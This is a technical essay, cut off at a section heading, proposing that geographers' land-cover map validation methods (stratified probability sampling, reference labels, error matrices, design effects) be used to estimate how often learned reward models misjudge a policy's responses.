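# Using land-cover map validation methods to measure the errors of learned reward functions

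## Map validation, reward models and the argument for joining them

A land-cover map divides the Earth's surface into small squares and gives each square a label such as forest, cropland or water. Software assigns the labels from satellite images, and some are wrong. Over about fifty years, geographers have settled on a method for estimating a map's error rate. They choose places at random, find out what is really there, and compare that with the map. A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's behavior, in place of human judgment, while the system trains. Its scores are sometimes wrong too. Developers usually test it on a fixed benchmark, which gives little idea of how often its scores are wrong for the system they are training, or on which kinds of behavior. The proposal is to use the geographers' method to estimate these errors.

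### How geographers validate a map

Land cover is what physically covers the ground, such as vegetation, bare soil or rock, buildings, and inland water. Governments and researchers use land-cover maps to track deforestation, habitat loss and the spread of cities. To make one, a map producer labels some training locations, fits a classifier to them, and runs the classifier on every pixel of an image archive. The most detailed of the widely used global maps have pixels ten meters wide.

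Land-cover maps contain errors for several reasons. A 30-meter pixel may be half forest, two-fifths cropland and a tenth water, but a map with one class per pixel must give it a single label. Persistent cloud spoils the images of some places. Definitions can also cause errors, because a fresh clear-cut in a managed forest counts as forest if the class describes how people use the land, but as something else if it describes what is growing there. Stehman and Foody, in *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products*, add that a different classifier, training set or image can produce a very different map of the same region, and that large-scale maps typically differ over much of the area they cover. They argue that each of these maps is an untested hypothesis until someone measures its accuracy.

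The practice of checking maps has been traced to about 1975. Congalton's 1991 synthesis brought it to the attention of the whole field of remote sensing (the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites). The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), through which space agencies coordinate their work, produced a first international protocol in 2006, and a widely used set of good practices followed in 2014. The current version of the protocol, 1.1, dates from November 2025. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), as this version is titled, advises producers to set aside at least 30 percent of a mapping budget for validation and divides the work into three parts.

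The sampling design is the rule for choosing which places to check. It has to yield a probability sample, in which pixels are selected at random and every pixel on the map has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Checking only places near roads does not yield one, because remote pixels have no chance of selection. Most producers do best with a stratified random sample. They divide the map into non-overlapping strata and draw pixels at random within each, so that rare classes get enough of them. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a newer set of guidelines for map makers, also recommends this. The strata can even be the classes of the map being tested, because the choice of strata affects the precision of the estimate but does not bias it.

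The response design is the procedure for deciding what is really at each sampled place. Interpreters may visit the place or study sharper images before assigning it a reference label. Their method has to be better than the one that made the map. Ideally, the interpreters had no part in making the map and cannot see its label for the place. Many geographers call the reference labels "ground truth", but Tyukavina and colleagues avoid the phrase because these labels contain errors too, including those from field visits.

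The analysis compares the map's labels with the reference labels in an error matrix. Each cell is an estimated share of the mapped area, calculated with formulas that correct for any stratum sampled more heavily than the rest. The matrix gives the overall accuracy, and the user's and producer's accuracy of each class. For forest, user's accuracy is the share of the area mapped as forest that is forest on the ground, and producer's accuracy is the share of the forest on the ground that the map shows as forest. Each accuracy estimate has a standard error.

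*Consensus land-cover mapping improves grassland classification in European mountain landscapes* gives an idea of the scale of map validation. It compared several maps using a sample of 1,460 points in the Alps and 1,410 in the Carpathians, stratified by the classes of a separate land-cover map, with at least 70 points in every class. Three experts examined each point on high-resolution images. The label came from the majority or from a single expert who was confident of it.

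The random draw makes the estimate trustworthy. If the analyst repeated the draw many times, the estimates would average out to the true value, which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimator. Any one estimate may still be far from the truth, so it is reported with a standard error. This reasoning, called design-based inference, needs no theory of how the classifier works or why it fails, and errors can cluster in one valley without biasing the estimate. It also doesn't require the items to be pieces of land, so it can be used elsewhere.

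Two habits of map validation apply directly to reward models. One is distrust of overall accuracy. Tyukavina and colleagues describe how Lamarche and colleagues compared several global maps of surface water by sampling three strata: places that were confidently land, places that were confidently water, and error-prone places such as shorelines and riverbanks. Every map scored between 98 and 100 percent overall, but between 74 and 89 percent in the error-prone stratum. Half of the sample came from that stratum, so a simple count of correct points would have given the worst map at most 87 percent. The overall figures were higher because the calculation weighted each stratum by its area, and shores and riverbanks cover very little of the Earth. Both sets of figures are correct, but someone interested in riverbanks needs those for the error-prone stratum.

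The other habit is refusing to count a test on held-out training data as validation. Map producers routinely run such tests to choose between classifiers or tune their settings. But training locations are often places where labels were easy to get or where an earlier version of the classifier did badly, so a score on them may be a poor estimate of the whole map's accuracy. Labelling mistakes also tend to appear in both the map and the held-out labels, which makes the map look more accurate than it is.

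### Reward models and how developers test them

For many tasks, people can recognize good work but can't write down a formula for it. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which improves a system by rewarding its better attempts and so needs a numerical score for each one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual solution as three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Researchers first tried the idea on control problems and other traditional reinforcement-learning tasks, and it became famous with ChatGPT.

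*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model as a function with adjustable parameters that takes a prompt and a response and typically returns a single number. Developers often build one by replacing a language model's output layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a score.

The training data are comparisons. Each record holds a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a labeler preferred, and a response y⁻ that the labeler rejected. The standard method assumes a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the chance that y⁺ wins depends on the gap between the two scores r:

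$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

If the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, its predicted chance of winning is 88 percent. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that chance, here about 0.13. If the preferred response scores 2 points lower, the chance drops to 12 percent and the loss rises to about 2.13. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss.

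The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 5 and 3 fit a comparison as well as scores of −40 and −42, so training doesn't fix a level above which a response counts as good. Anyone who wants to classify a single response as good or bad by its score has to choose a cutoff. The comparisons are also judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that fits such data well will reproduce the mistake.

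Liu and colleagues describe other reward model designs, including models that write a critique before scoring, models that score each step of a solution separately, and models that take two responses and return the better one. The design determines whether validation has to check whole responses, steps or pairs.

With a reward model in hand, the developer turns to the policy, which for a language model is the distribution of its responses to each prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives a compact statement of the setup, in which the developer looks for the policy π with the highest value of

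$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The expression does not distinguish deserved high scores from mistaken ones, so training can make a response more common *because* the reward model scores it too highly. Lambert therefore treats reward models as proxies for the true objective.

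Developers also use reward models to choose the highest-scoring of several generated responses and to filter data for later training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is now only one part of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, an automatic check such as a set of unit tests. A verifier can also pass bad work, and how often it does so is the same kind of question as how often a reward model errs.

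Developers mostly test reward models by their accuracy on fixed benchmarks. RewardBench, one of the first, contains just under 3,000 triplets of a prompt, a better response and a worse one, in four subsets: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. According to *RightDiff* (2026), the official score for each subset is the fraction of triplets in which the better response gets the higher reward. Later benchmarks vary the format. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes RewardBench 2 as having 1,865 samples and mainly requiring the model to pick the best of four responses. Such tests are easy to repeat and use the same items for every reward model, which makes them useful for comparing models.

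These benchmark scores are much less useful for learning how often a reward model misjudges a given policy's responses. The triplets are not a random sample of those responses, and the size of each subset reflects what the benchmark's makers assembled. Suppose a reward model is right on 95 percent of easy items and 70 percent of hard ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it scores 82.5 percent. Its accuracy on the policy's responses would be nearly 94 percent if 95 percent of the items were easy, and 75 percent if 80 percent were hard, but the benchmark score would be the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues reach a related conclusion from experiments. They find that evaluation relies heavily on this kind of accuracy, which may not match how well a reward model performs when developers use it to select responses or train a policy.

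### What corresponds to what

The proposal treats the reward model as a map of behavior. A developer would take all the responses a policy gave over some period, divide them into regions, draw a random sample from each region, and have people carefully judge the sampled responses. The developer would then analyze the results in the same way as for a land-cover map.

| In map validation | In the validation of a reward model |
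|---|---|
| A pixel | A response to a prompt |
| The map's class for that pixel, such as forest | The reward model's verdict on that response, such as "good" for a score above a chosen cutoff |
| Ground truth (the reference label) | The considered judgment of people with more time, information or expertise |
| A region of the map, such as riverbanks | A region of behavior, such as answers to medical questions |

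For a reward model, user's accuracy for the verdict "good" is the share of responses scored as good that really are good. The rest are accepted error, meaning bad responses that the model scored as good. Producer's accuracy for "bad" is the share of all bad responses that the model scores as bad. Both figures are more informative than a single accuracy figure, particularly where bad responses are rare. If one response in a hundred is bad, a reward model that approves everything is 99 percent accurate but identifies none of the bad responses.

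The analogy between maps and reward models is imperfect. A pixel has a fixed position and borders on other pixels, but regions of behavior have no agreed boundaries, so someone has to define them. Land also changes more slowly than a policy in training, whose responses can shift from one day to the next.

No published work seems to have applied the land-cover protocol by name to reward models. Searches of arXiv, the web and discussion forums, repeated in December 2026, found none. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) comes closest. Its method sorts a pool of outputs into strata by their automatic scores, draws a set number from each stratum for people to rate, and combines the ratings into an unbiased estimate of the pool's average quality. The basic version uses the automatic scores only to decide how to allocate the human ratings. The method estimates the quality of the outputs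 rather than a reward model's error rate, but the same labelled sample could be used to estimate both.

Other related papers address parts of the problem. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents GLIDE, a software library for evaluating AI systems. GLIDE can divide a labelling budget among strata by size, or assign extra labels to the strata where the automatic scores vary most. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) covers measuring the error rate of a classifier already in use when labels are scarce.

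AI research already uses these statistics. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* draws on Cochran's 1977 sampling textbook, as do Tyukavina and colleagues. Geographers could mainly add the practices around the formulas: rules about who assigns the reference labels and what they may see beforehand, separate error figures for each class, and a long record of how validations have gone wrong.

### The argument in seven premises

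Whether the transfer works depends on seven claims, any of which could be false in a particular case.

1. There is a definable population of behavior. Someone can state which responses count, for example every response that one version of a model gave in March. The reward model's error rate on that population is then a definite number, even if nobody knows it.
2. The developer can divide the population into regions before any labelling starts, and can give every item a known chance, above zero, of entering the sample. If the logging system discards long conversations, they have no chance of selection and the estimate does not cover them.
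3. The estimator matches the design. A developer who samples low-scoring responses at ten times the rate of high-scoring ones has to give each of them a tenth of the weight in the calculation.
4. The reference label is right, or is at least better than the reward model's verdict and independent of its errors.
5. Enough labels are affordable. A careful judgment of a long piece of code or a legal argument may take an expert hours.
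6. The population sampled is the one that matters. Once a policy trains against the reward model its responses change, and an estimate from before the training may not describe them.
7. The estimate bears on a decision. Someone would act differently on learning that the error rate was 10 percent and not 2, perhaps by retraining the reward model or keeping it away from one kind of task.

Unbiasedness rests on premises 1 to 4, and usefulness on premises 5 to 7.

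Premise 4 differs from the first three premises in its group, which a developer can satisfy by keeping good records and following the rules of sampling. Those three guarantee an unbiased estimate of how often the reward model and the reference label *disagree*, but disagreement equals error only if the reference label is right. Suppose every verdict is either "good" or "bad", the reward model is wrong on 10 percent of responses, and the people who check it are wrong on 5 percent, independently of the model. The two will then disagree on 14 percent of responses, which overstates the reward model's error rate. The weaker form of premise 4 therefore still leaves some bias for the analyst to correct. Shared mistakes make the estimate too low. If a confident tone raises the score and also persuades the human judges, the resulting errors never appear as disagreements, however large the sample.

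Failures of the premises about usefulness are easier to see. With 50 randomly chosen labels and a true error rate of 10 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 18 percent. The estimator is still unbiased, but the interval is too wide to help a developer who would accept an error rate of 5 percent and reject one of 15 percent. More labels would narrow the interval, but they would not help if premise 6 or 7 failed. If premise 6 fails, the developer may have an excellent estimate for a policy that is no longer in use. If premise 7 fails, the sampling may be faultless, but the release goes ahead regardless of the estimate.

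## What is being sampled: the population, the unit and the list

Premise 1 requires a population of behavior that someone can define. Defining the population is easy for a map, because a map is a file with a fixed number of pixels that a computer can list. A policy is a rule that produces a new response each time it receives a prompt, and it may answer the same prompt differently the next time, so nobody can list all the responses it could give.

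Geographers face a version of this problem when they sample points instead of pixels, because a region contains infinitely many points. Tyukavina and colleagues explain that the analyst then replaces the list with an area frame, which is the boundary of the region, and picks random locations inside it. A developer can do something similar with responses, drawing as many random ones for a given prompt as the budget allows. But the prompts come from users, and they have no such boundary to sample within. The developer usually knows them only through a log of past use.

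### The log or the policy behind it

The simplest solution is to make the log the population. The developer freezes one version of the policy, stores every response it gives in March, and treats those N responses as a finite list, like pixels. Let e be 1 for a response that the reward model misjudges and 0 for any other. The target is

$$\theta_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

This is a definite number, and the only randomness comes from which responses are drawn for labelling. The developer does not need a theory of why users sent the prompts they did. But the estimate applies only to March's responses, not to April's or to those the same policy would have given if March were repeated.

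The other solution is to treat the log as a random sample from something larger. The target is then the error rate over everything the policy would produce:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[e(x,y)]$$

Here D is the distribution of prompts and π is the policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call the resulting mix of prompts and responses the policy-induced distribution. They distinguish it from the audit distribution, whatever mix someone uses to test the reward model.

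Statisticians call θ a superpopulation mean. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, split the error of an estimate of it into two parts:

$$\hat\theta - \theta = (\hat\theta - \theta_N) + (\theta_N - \theta)$$

The first bracketed term is the error from labelling only some of the log. The second is the difference between the log and the policy, which would remain even if experts labelled every response in the log. This difference adds variance, but usually little when the log is large.

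Targeting the superpopulation also adds an assumption, which matters more. In *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, Skalnes and Oberst (2026) explain that when the population is a fixed list, all the randomness comes from the sampling step, whereas when the target is the superpopulation, the analyst also assumes that the listed items are independent draws from one distribution. A random number generator makes the sampling step random, but nothing comparable ensures that the prompts meet this assumption. Users sent them for their own reasons, and an exam season or a news story can change the mix within a week.

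If each prompt stands alone, the developer can compromise by keeping March's prompts fixed and treating only the responses as random. The responses are random because the policy samples them. The estimate then describes how the reward model handles this policy on those prompts, with no assumption about future users.

So premise 1 can hold if the developer says which target is meant. The log is the safer default. It also partly meets a condition for safety tests in Kaur's (2026) *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, that the test inputs represent the inputs in deployment. A log of real use represents them for the period it covers, while a developer who uses invented prompts has to argue separately that they are representative. Either target requires a frozen policy, since a policy in training gives a different population after every update.

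### Gaps in the list

The sampling frame is the list that the developer can draw from, and it may not match the population. Responses can be missing from the list because a user opted out of storage, a session crashed before the system saved it, or a safety filter blocked the response before it reached the log. Responses can also be listed more than once. If a retry writes the same response to the log twice, that response has about twice the chance of selection.

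If items are missing, the developer can redefine the population as "all stored responses from March" and report roughly what share is missing. Tyukavina and colleagues allow the same approach for maps, but consider it less satisfactory than covering the whole region.

Logged responses that appeared in the reward model's training data should stay in the list, even if a developer wants to remove them to make the test fair. The map protocol advises against leaving out training locations because they are still part of the mapped region, and an estimate that excludes them is valid only for the rest. If the sample includes a response from the training data, someone should label it afresh.

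Discarding sampled responses because they look too similar to one another doesn't make the inference more valid, since design-based inference doesn't require independent items. It also changes the inclusion probabilities, in ways that may be impossible to work out.

### The unit, and what counts as agreement

The developer also has to decide what counts as one item. Reward models score several kinds of things, and each kind needs its own definition of a correct judgment. In the table below, a trajectory is the full sequence of steps an agent takes on a task.

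| Unit | The reward model is right if | The error rate is the share of |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Its score is on the same side of a cutoff as the reference verdict | Responses wrongly passed or failed |
| Pair of responses to one prompt | It gives the higher score to the response that the reference judges prefer | Pairs in the wrong order |
| Step | Its verdict on the step matches the reference verdict | Steps misjudged |
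| Trajectory | Its score for the whole is within a set tolerance of the reference score | Trajectories scored too high or too low |

The share of steps that a reward model misjudges does not determine the share of trajectories that contain an error. Suppose the model misjudges 2 percent of steps and every trajectory has 20 steps. If the errors fall independently, 33 percent of trajectories contain at least one. If every step in an affected trajectory is misjudged, the share is only 2 percent. If no trajectory has more than one error, it is 40 percent.

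The rule in geography is to judge agreement at the scale of the map that people will use. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a common mistake, in which analysts compare a single map label with a single reference label for each block of pixels. This measures the accuracy of a coarser map than the one people use. A developer who uses a reward model's step scores in training makes the same mistake by testing only whether the average score predicts a correct final answer. The test has to check individual steps. The judges can still read the whole trajectory before labelling a step, much as an interpreter looks at the land around a pixel.

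Comparing a reward model's raw scores with true scores doesn't work for models that learn from preferences, because training uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. A developer could add any amount b(x) to all the scores for prompt x, and the reward would fit every comparison equally well, so more comparisons of the same kind can't determine the level of the scores for each prompt.

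This affects cutoffs too. A reward model might give 1 to a right arithmetic answer and −1 to a wrong one, and 6 to a good poem and 4 to a bad one. It would order both pairs correctly, but a cutoff of 3 would reject both answers and accept both poems, so half of the decisions would be wrong. No single cutoff would bring the error rate below 25 percent.

Whether those errors matter depends on what the scores are for. If the developer uses one cutoff to filter training data, the bad poem really does get through. In reinforcement learning with the KL penalty, the shifts are harmless. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard solution for the best policy, in which each response's probability is proportional to

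$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Adding b(x) multiplies this by the same factor for every response to the prompt, so the probabilities stay the same. Pairs are therefore a more natural unit for a reward model used to train a policy or pick the best of several responses, while single responses suit one used to pass or fail work. An error rate for single responses depends on both the reward model and its cutoff, so a different cutoff needs a new estimate, though not new labels if the developer kept the scores.

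Two reward models can rank every pair identically and still produce different policies, because the size of the gap between two scores affects how strongly training favors one response over the other. A developer who cares about this can check whether each gap is within some tolerance of the true gap. If 88 percent of judges prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the true gap at about 2 points, but measuring that percentage takes many judges per pair. A tolerance on the score itself makes sense only where the score has a fixed meaning, such as the share of unit tests a program will pass. Such a score is like the percentage of tree cover that some maps give for each pixel, and geographers find those maps harder to validate than maps of classes.

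If the unit is a pair of responses, the developer often has to generate the second one from the same frozen policy, because logs often hold only one response per prompt. Many of these pairs will be close to equal, so the developer needs a rule for ties before labelling begins. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests AI judges on RewardBench 2, leaves out that benchmark's subset of ties because it doesn't fit a task of choosing one best response. That is reasonable for comparing judges, but in an estimate for a particular policy, dropping the near-ties would remove part of the population, and probably the part where the reward model errs most.

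### Steps come in clusters

Judging one step of a trajectory usually means reading the steps before it, so labelling the other steps takes little extra work. A natural design is to draw whole trajectories at random and label every step in them, which survey statisticians call one-stage cluster sampling. In two-stage cluster sampling, the judges label only a random sample of steps from each chosen trajectory.

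The labels in one cluster tend to resemble each other. If the reward model misunderstands a task, it will probably misjudge several steps of it, and the tenth label from that trajectory then adds less information than a label from a new one. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, uses a standard correction that goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish. With m labels per cluster and a correlation of ρ between errors in the same cluster, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by the design effect:

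$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

In a sample of 100 trajectories of 20 steps each, with a correlation of 0.2 between errors in the same trajectory, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 2,000 labels therefore give about as much precision as 417 independent ones. If the error rate is 10 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about ±2.9 percentage points, compared with ±1.3 if the labels are treated as independent.

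Labelling more steps from the same trajectories soon adds little information. Labelling 10 steps in each of the 100 trajectories halves the number of labels but still gives the equivalent of 357 independent ones. However long the trajectories are, 100 of them can never give the equivalent of more than 500 independent labels. Spreading 2,000 labels over 400 trajectories, at five steps each, would give the equivalent of about 1,111, but the judges would have four times as many trajectories to read.

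A correlation of 0.2 is a realistic guess. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. On its main measure, answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258. This gave a design effect of 5.90, which reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 answers to 407. Naming people is a different task from judging steps, so a developer should estimate the correlation from the labelled sample itself.

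Clusters can also be unplanned, as when one user sends fifty similar prompts. In RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, each prompt has three better and three worse responses, which combine into nine pairs. The nine results are far from independent because they share six responses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for such groups. The correction grows with the agreement within a group, from no change if the results are unrelated to counting the whole group as one observation if they always agree. Anglin found in simulations that when there are few clusters, formula-based intervals need fewer degrees of freedom as well as a corrected sample size, which widens them further.

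The correction applies to the error rate of one reward model. When two reward models are compared on the same items, the correction can be in the wrong direction, because an item that is hard for both cancels out of the difference between their error rates. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about its own comparisons between language models.

If half the trajectories have 5 steps and half have 45, a step drawn at random from the full list has a 90% chance of coming from a long trajectory. This is correct for estimating the error rate per step, but estimating a rate per trajectory would require reweighting the sample.

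### Samples of convenience

Everything so far assumes a probability sample, but most of the labelled data that developers already have were gathered in other ways, for good reasons that have little to do with any policy's population. For example, *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark of agent behavior, ran three small models on candidate pairs, sorted the pairs by difficulty, and kept mainly those of medium difficulty. Pairs that every model gets right would not have helped to distinguish between reward models. But no pair has a known probability of having been selected from a given policy's responses, so no weighting of the pairs can turn accuracy on the benchmark into an estimate for that policy.

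The choice of pairs can change which reward model scores higher. In *RM-Bench* (2024), Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B is right on 89.0 percent of easy pairs and 46.6 percent of hard ones, while URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B is right on 84.0 and 53.0 percent. On a mixture of the two kinds, Skywork scores higher if more than about 56 percent of the pairs are easy, and URM scores higher if fewer are. Only a sample from the policy can show what share of its own pairs are easy.

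Benchmark makers also set the weights by judgment. In its overall score, *RewardBench* (2024) gives the section made from older datasets half the weight of each other section, partly because that section's labels are noisy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) warns that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good training, and that results depend on the developer's setup.

A developer with a convenience sample may try to repair it after the fact. Map makers have the same problem with field labels collected from the roadside, and *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how far repair can go. The study uses five European regions where farmers' declarations give the crop on every declared parcel, so the true accuracy of a crop map is known. The researchers simulated six ways field teams collect labels in practice, such as staying near roads,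 avoiding high ground or skipping small parcels. Each simulated campaign collected 1,000 labels, and the researchers trained a classifier on them and tested it on held-out ones.

The held-out labels overstated accuracy by up to 0.20 on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines user's and producer's accuracy for each class and averages the results over the classes. In these regions, favoring large parcels caused the most bias and staying near roads caused almost none. Convenience sampling biases the result only if the classifier performs differently in the places that the team missed.

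One popular remedy is to hold out whole 5-kilometer blocks, so that test labels are not next to training labels. In the worst case this still left an error of 0.18, since the blocks contain the same unrepresentative parcels. Reweighting did better. The researchers trained a second model to tell labelled parcels from a random sample of all parcels, using features from satellite images. If it gives a labelled parcel a probability q of belonging to the labelled set, that parcel gets the weight

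$$w = \frac{1-q}{q}$$

Parcels of a kind that teams often visit (q = 0.9) get a weight of 0.11, while those of a rarely visited kind (q = 0.1) get a weight of 9. Using these weights together with the classifier's predictions for unlabelled parcels cut the worst average error to 0.07, and the weights alone did nearly as well.

Reweighting requires the classifier to err equally often on labelled and unlabelled parcels with the same features. It also requires some labels for every kind of parcel, because it cannot correct for kinds that nobody sampled. Even when both requirements are met, the estimate loses precision, because a few labels can carry most of the weight. In the European tests, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 89 percent of runs. For a set of roadside photographs from Kenya, the correction lowered the estimated score from 0.93 to 0.61, but the 2,478 labels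 gave about as much precision as 20 equally weighted ones, and the interval ran from 0.34 to 0.82.

A developer could try the same method on labelled responses, with the log in place of the region. It would be most plausible where the labels were collected for reasons unrelated to the reward model's mistakes, say because one team happened to review coding questions in English. It would fail for responses that the reward model had approved but users had reported as bad. These responses enter the sample because they are errors, so the error rate among them will be higher than among unreported responses with similar features. Benchmark pairs chosen for difficulty have a similar problem. *Agent-RewardBench* found that pairs that were hard for its small filtering models also tended to be hard for other models. Difficulty measured this way can't be added to the features used for reweighting, because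 measuring it requires knowing which response in each pair is better, and the pairs in the log lack that label.

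## Dividing behavior into regions

A developer with a complete log can always draw a new sample instead of repairing an old one. Premise 2 requires the developer to divide the responses into regions before anyone labels them, and to give every response a known, nonzero chance of selection. A computer can handle the random draw, but choosing the regions is harder because responses, unlike map pixels, have no location.

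### Strata and reporting regions

Olofsson (2025), in *Accuracy and Area Estimation*, gives two main reasons for dividing a population before sampling. An analyst may want a separate estimate for one part of it, such as a country on a world map, which geographers call a reporting region. Or the analyst may want a more precise estimate for the whole, and so put all the doubtful pixels in their own group. Both kinds of part are strata if the analyst samples from each separately, and the formulas are then the same.

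For a reward model, answers to medical questions would be a natural reporting region. Responses that score within half a point of the cutoff would make a useful stratum, though few people would ask for their error rate. Strata must cover the whole log without overlapping, and the developer can't change them after drawing the sample. Reporting regions can overlap, since an answer can be both medical and in Portuguese, and the developer can add one later if a customer asks about it.

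### Building strata from the model under test

The easiest strata to define are based on the reward model's own scores, which the developer already has for every response. Using these scores to define strata does not make the test circular.

Suppose the reward model gives high scores to 9,000 of 10,000 responses and low scores to the rest, and that it misjudges 4 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.6 percent. To estimate this rate, the developer draws responses at random from each group and has experts label them. Each group's estimate averages out to its true rate, so the weighted total averages out to 6.6 percent. If the developer had split the responses by tossing coins, both groups would have had error rates of about 6.6 percent, and the total would still have averaged out to 6.6 percent. The score only determines which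 group a response is in, and the experts decide whether the reward model judged it correctly, so the calculation doesn't assume that high-scoring responses are good.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* with a very unreliable score, the confidence that language models report in their own answers. On one benchmark, a model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 59.6 percentage points. They sorted answers into strata by confidence and simulated thousands of partial audits of questions with known answers. GPT-5.5 was right on 80.54 percent of one set, and the audits estimated that figure with almost no bias.

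The choice of strata does affect precision. Let p be the overall error rate, p_h the rate in stratum h, and W_h that stratum's share of the log. Then

$$p(1-p) = \sum_h W_h\, p_h(1-p_h) + \sum_h W_h\,(p_h-p)^2$$

The left side, divided by the number of labels, is the variance of the estimate from a simple random sample. If the developer samples each stratum in proportion to its size, the last term drops out. In the example above, this reduces the variance by about 10 percent. Strata improve precision only if their error rates differ, so strata assigned by coin toss would reduce the variance by almost nothing. Dividing the labels poorly among the strata can also cancel the gain. With 200 labels, the typical error in the GPT-5.5 audits was 2.46 points under proportional sampling but 4.56 points with equal numbers from each stratum. A simple random sample would have given about 2.8.

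The test would become circular if the experts saw the scores and let them influence their labels. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) avoided this problem when checking an automatic judge. It gave experts 15 outputs from each of nine models, spread over the judge's different verdicts, but withheld the verdicts and the models' names. The paper acknowledges that the resulting figures describe the sample, not the judge's average reliability on the benchmark.

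A labelled sample can also remain useful after the model that supplied its strata is replaced. Tyukavina and colleagues allow analysts to test several maps on one sample, as long as they keep the original strata and weights. A developer could likewise test a retrained reward model on the same log, provided the retraining did not use the labels.

### Five ways to divide behavior

A division can provide strata only if the developer can compute it for every item before labelling and each item falls into exactly one stratum. The parts need to mean something to the person reading the results only if they are used as reporting regions.

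| Division | Computable before labelling | Non-overlapping | Complete | Meaningful to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task type | Yes, with an automatic classifier | With a rule for mixed requests | With an "other" class | Yes |
| Reward model's score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not very |
| Disagreement among reward models | Yes, if they all score the whole log | Yes | Yes | Mainly to developers |
| Clusters of text embeddings | Yes | If each item gets one cluster | If small clusters stay in | Once someone has named them |
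| Policy that produced the behavior | Yes, if the log records it | Yes | Yes | To someone comparing policies |

Task type is the obvious choice for reporting, and published taxonomies exist. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) sorts messages into seven broad topics, including writing, practical guidance, technical help and a catch-all. A classifier would have to apply the taxonomy to the whole log, and it would make mistakes. These mistakes would not bias the estimate, but a stratum called "medical" would contain the responses that the classifier labels medical, which may differ from those that are. If that difference matters, the experts can record the true topic of each sampled response, and the developer can treat the truly medical responses as a reporting region that cuts across the strata.

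Dividing behavior by task type may do little to improve precision if the reward model errs about equally often on every type. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly concludes that sampling strata at different rates saves the most human reviews when an automatic judge predicts people's ratings well on some dimensions and poorly on others.

Scores are easier to divide. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) cuts a judge's confidence scores into bins with equal numbers of items. But when a reward model is trained on comparisons, the level of its scores can vary arbitrarily from prompt to prompt, so a stratum of high scores might contain mostly poems. Dividing by task type first and then by score within each type reduces this problem. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* does this for 2,017 preference comparisons, with four task groups and ten score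 bins in each group. The developer can use the groups as reporting regions and the bins to improve precision. If the items are pairs of responses to the same prompt, the developer can use the gap between the two scores instead of the scores themselves.

Analysts who compare several maps often concentrate on the places where the maps differ, and a developer can similarly divide responses by whether reward models agree on them. If one model rates a response as good and another rates it as bad, one of them must be wrong. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, so the developer also has to sample the responses on which they agree.

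An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have similar embeddings. Clio, a system that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, uses embeddings to study how people use AI. A language model summarizes each conversation, an algorithm groups the summaries by their embeddings, and a language model names the groups. The groups can reveal kinds of use that nobody thought to put in a taxonomy. But Clio drops very small groups to protect privacy, so a developer who used its groups as strata would need another stratum for the leftover conversations. The groups may also change when the algorithm runs again, so the developer has to freeze them before drawing the sample.

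Dividing by policy version is useful only if the log covers several versions, since a single frozen policy would give only one stratum. Map makers do something similar when they treat each year of a multi-year map as a stratum.

### Buffers around rare cases

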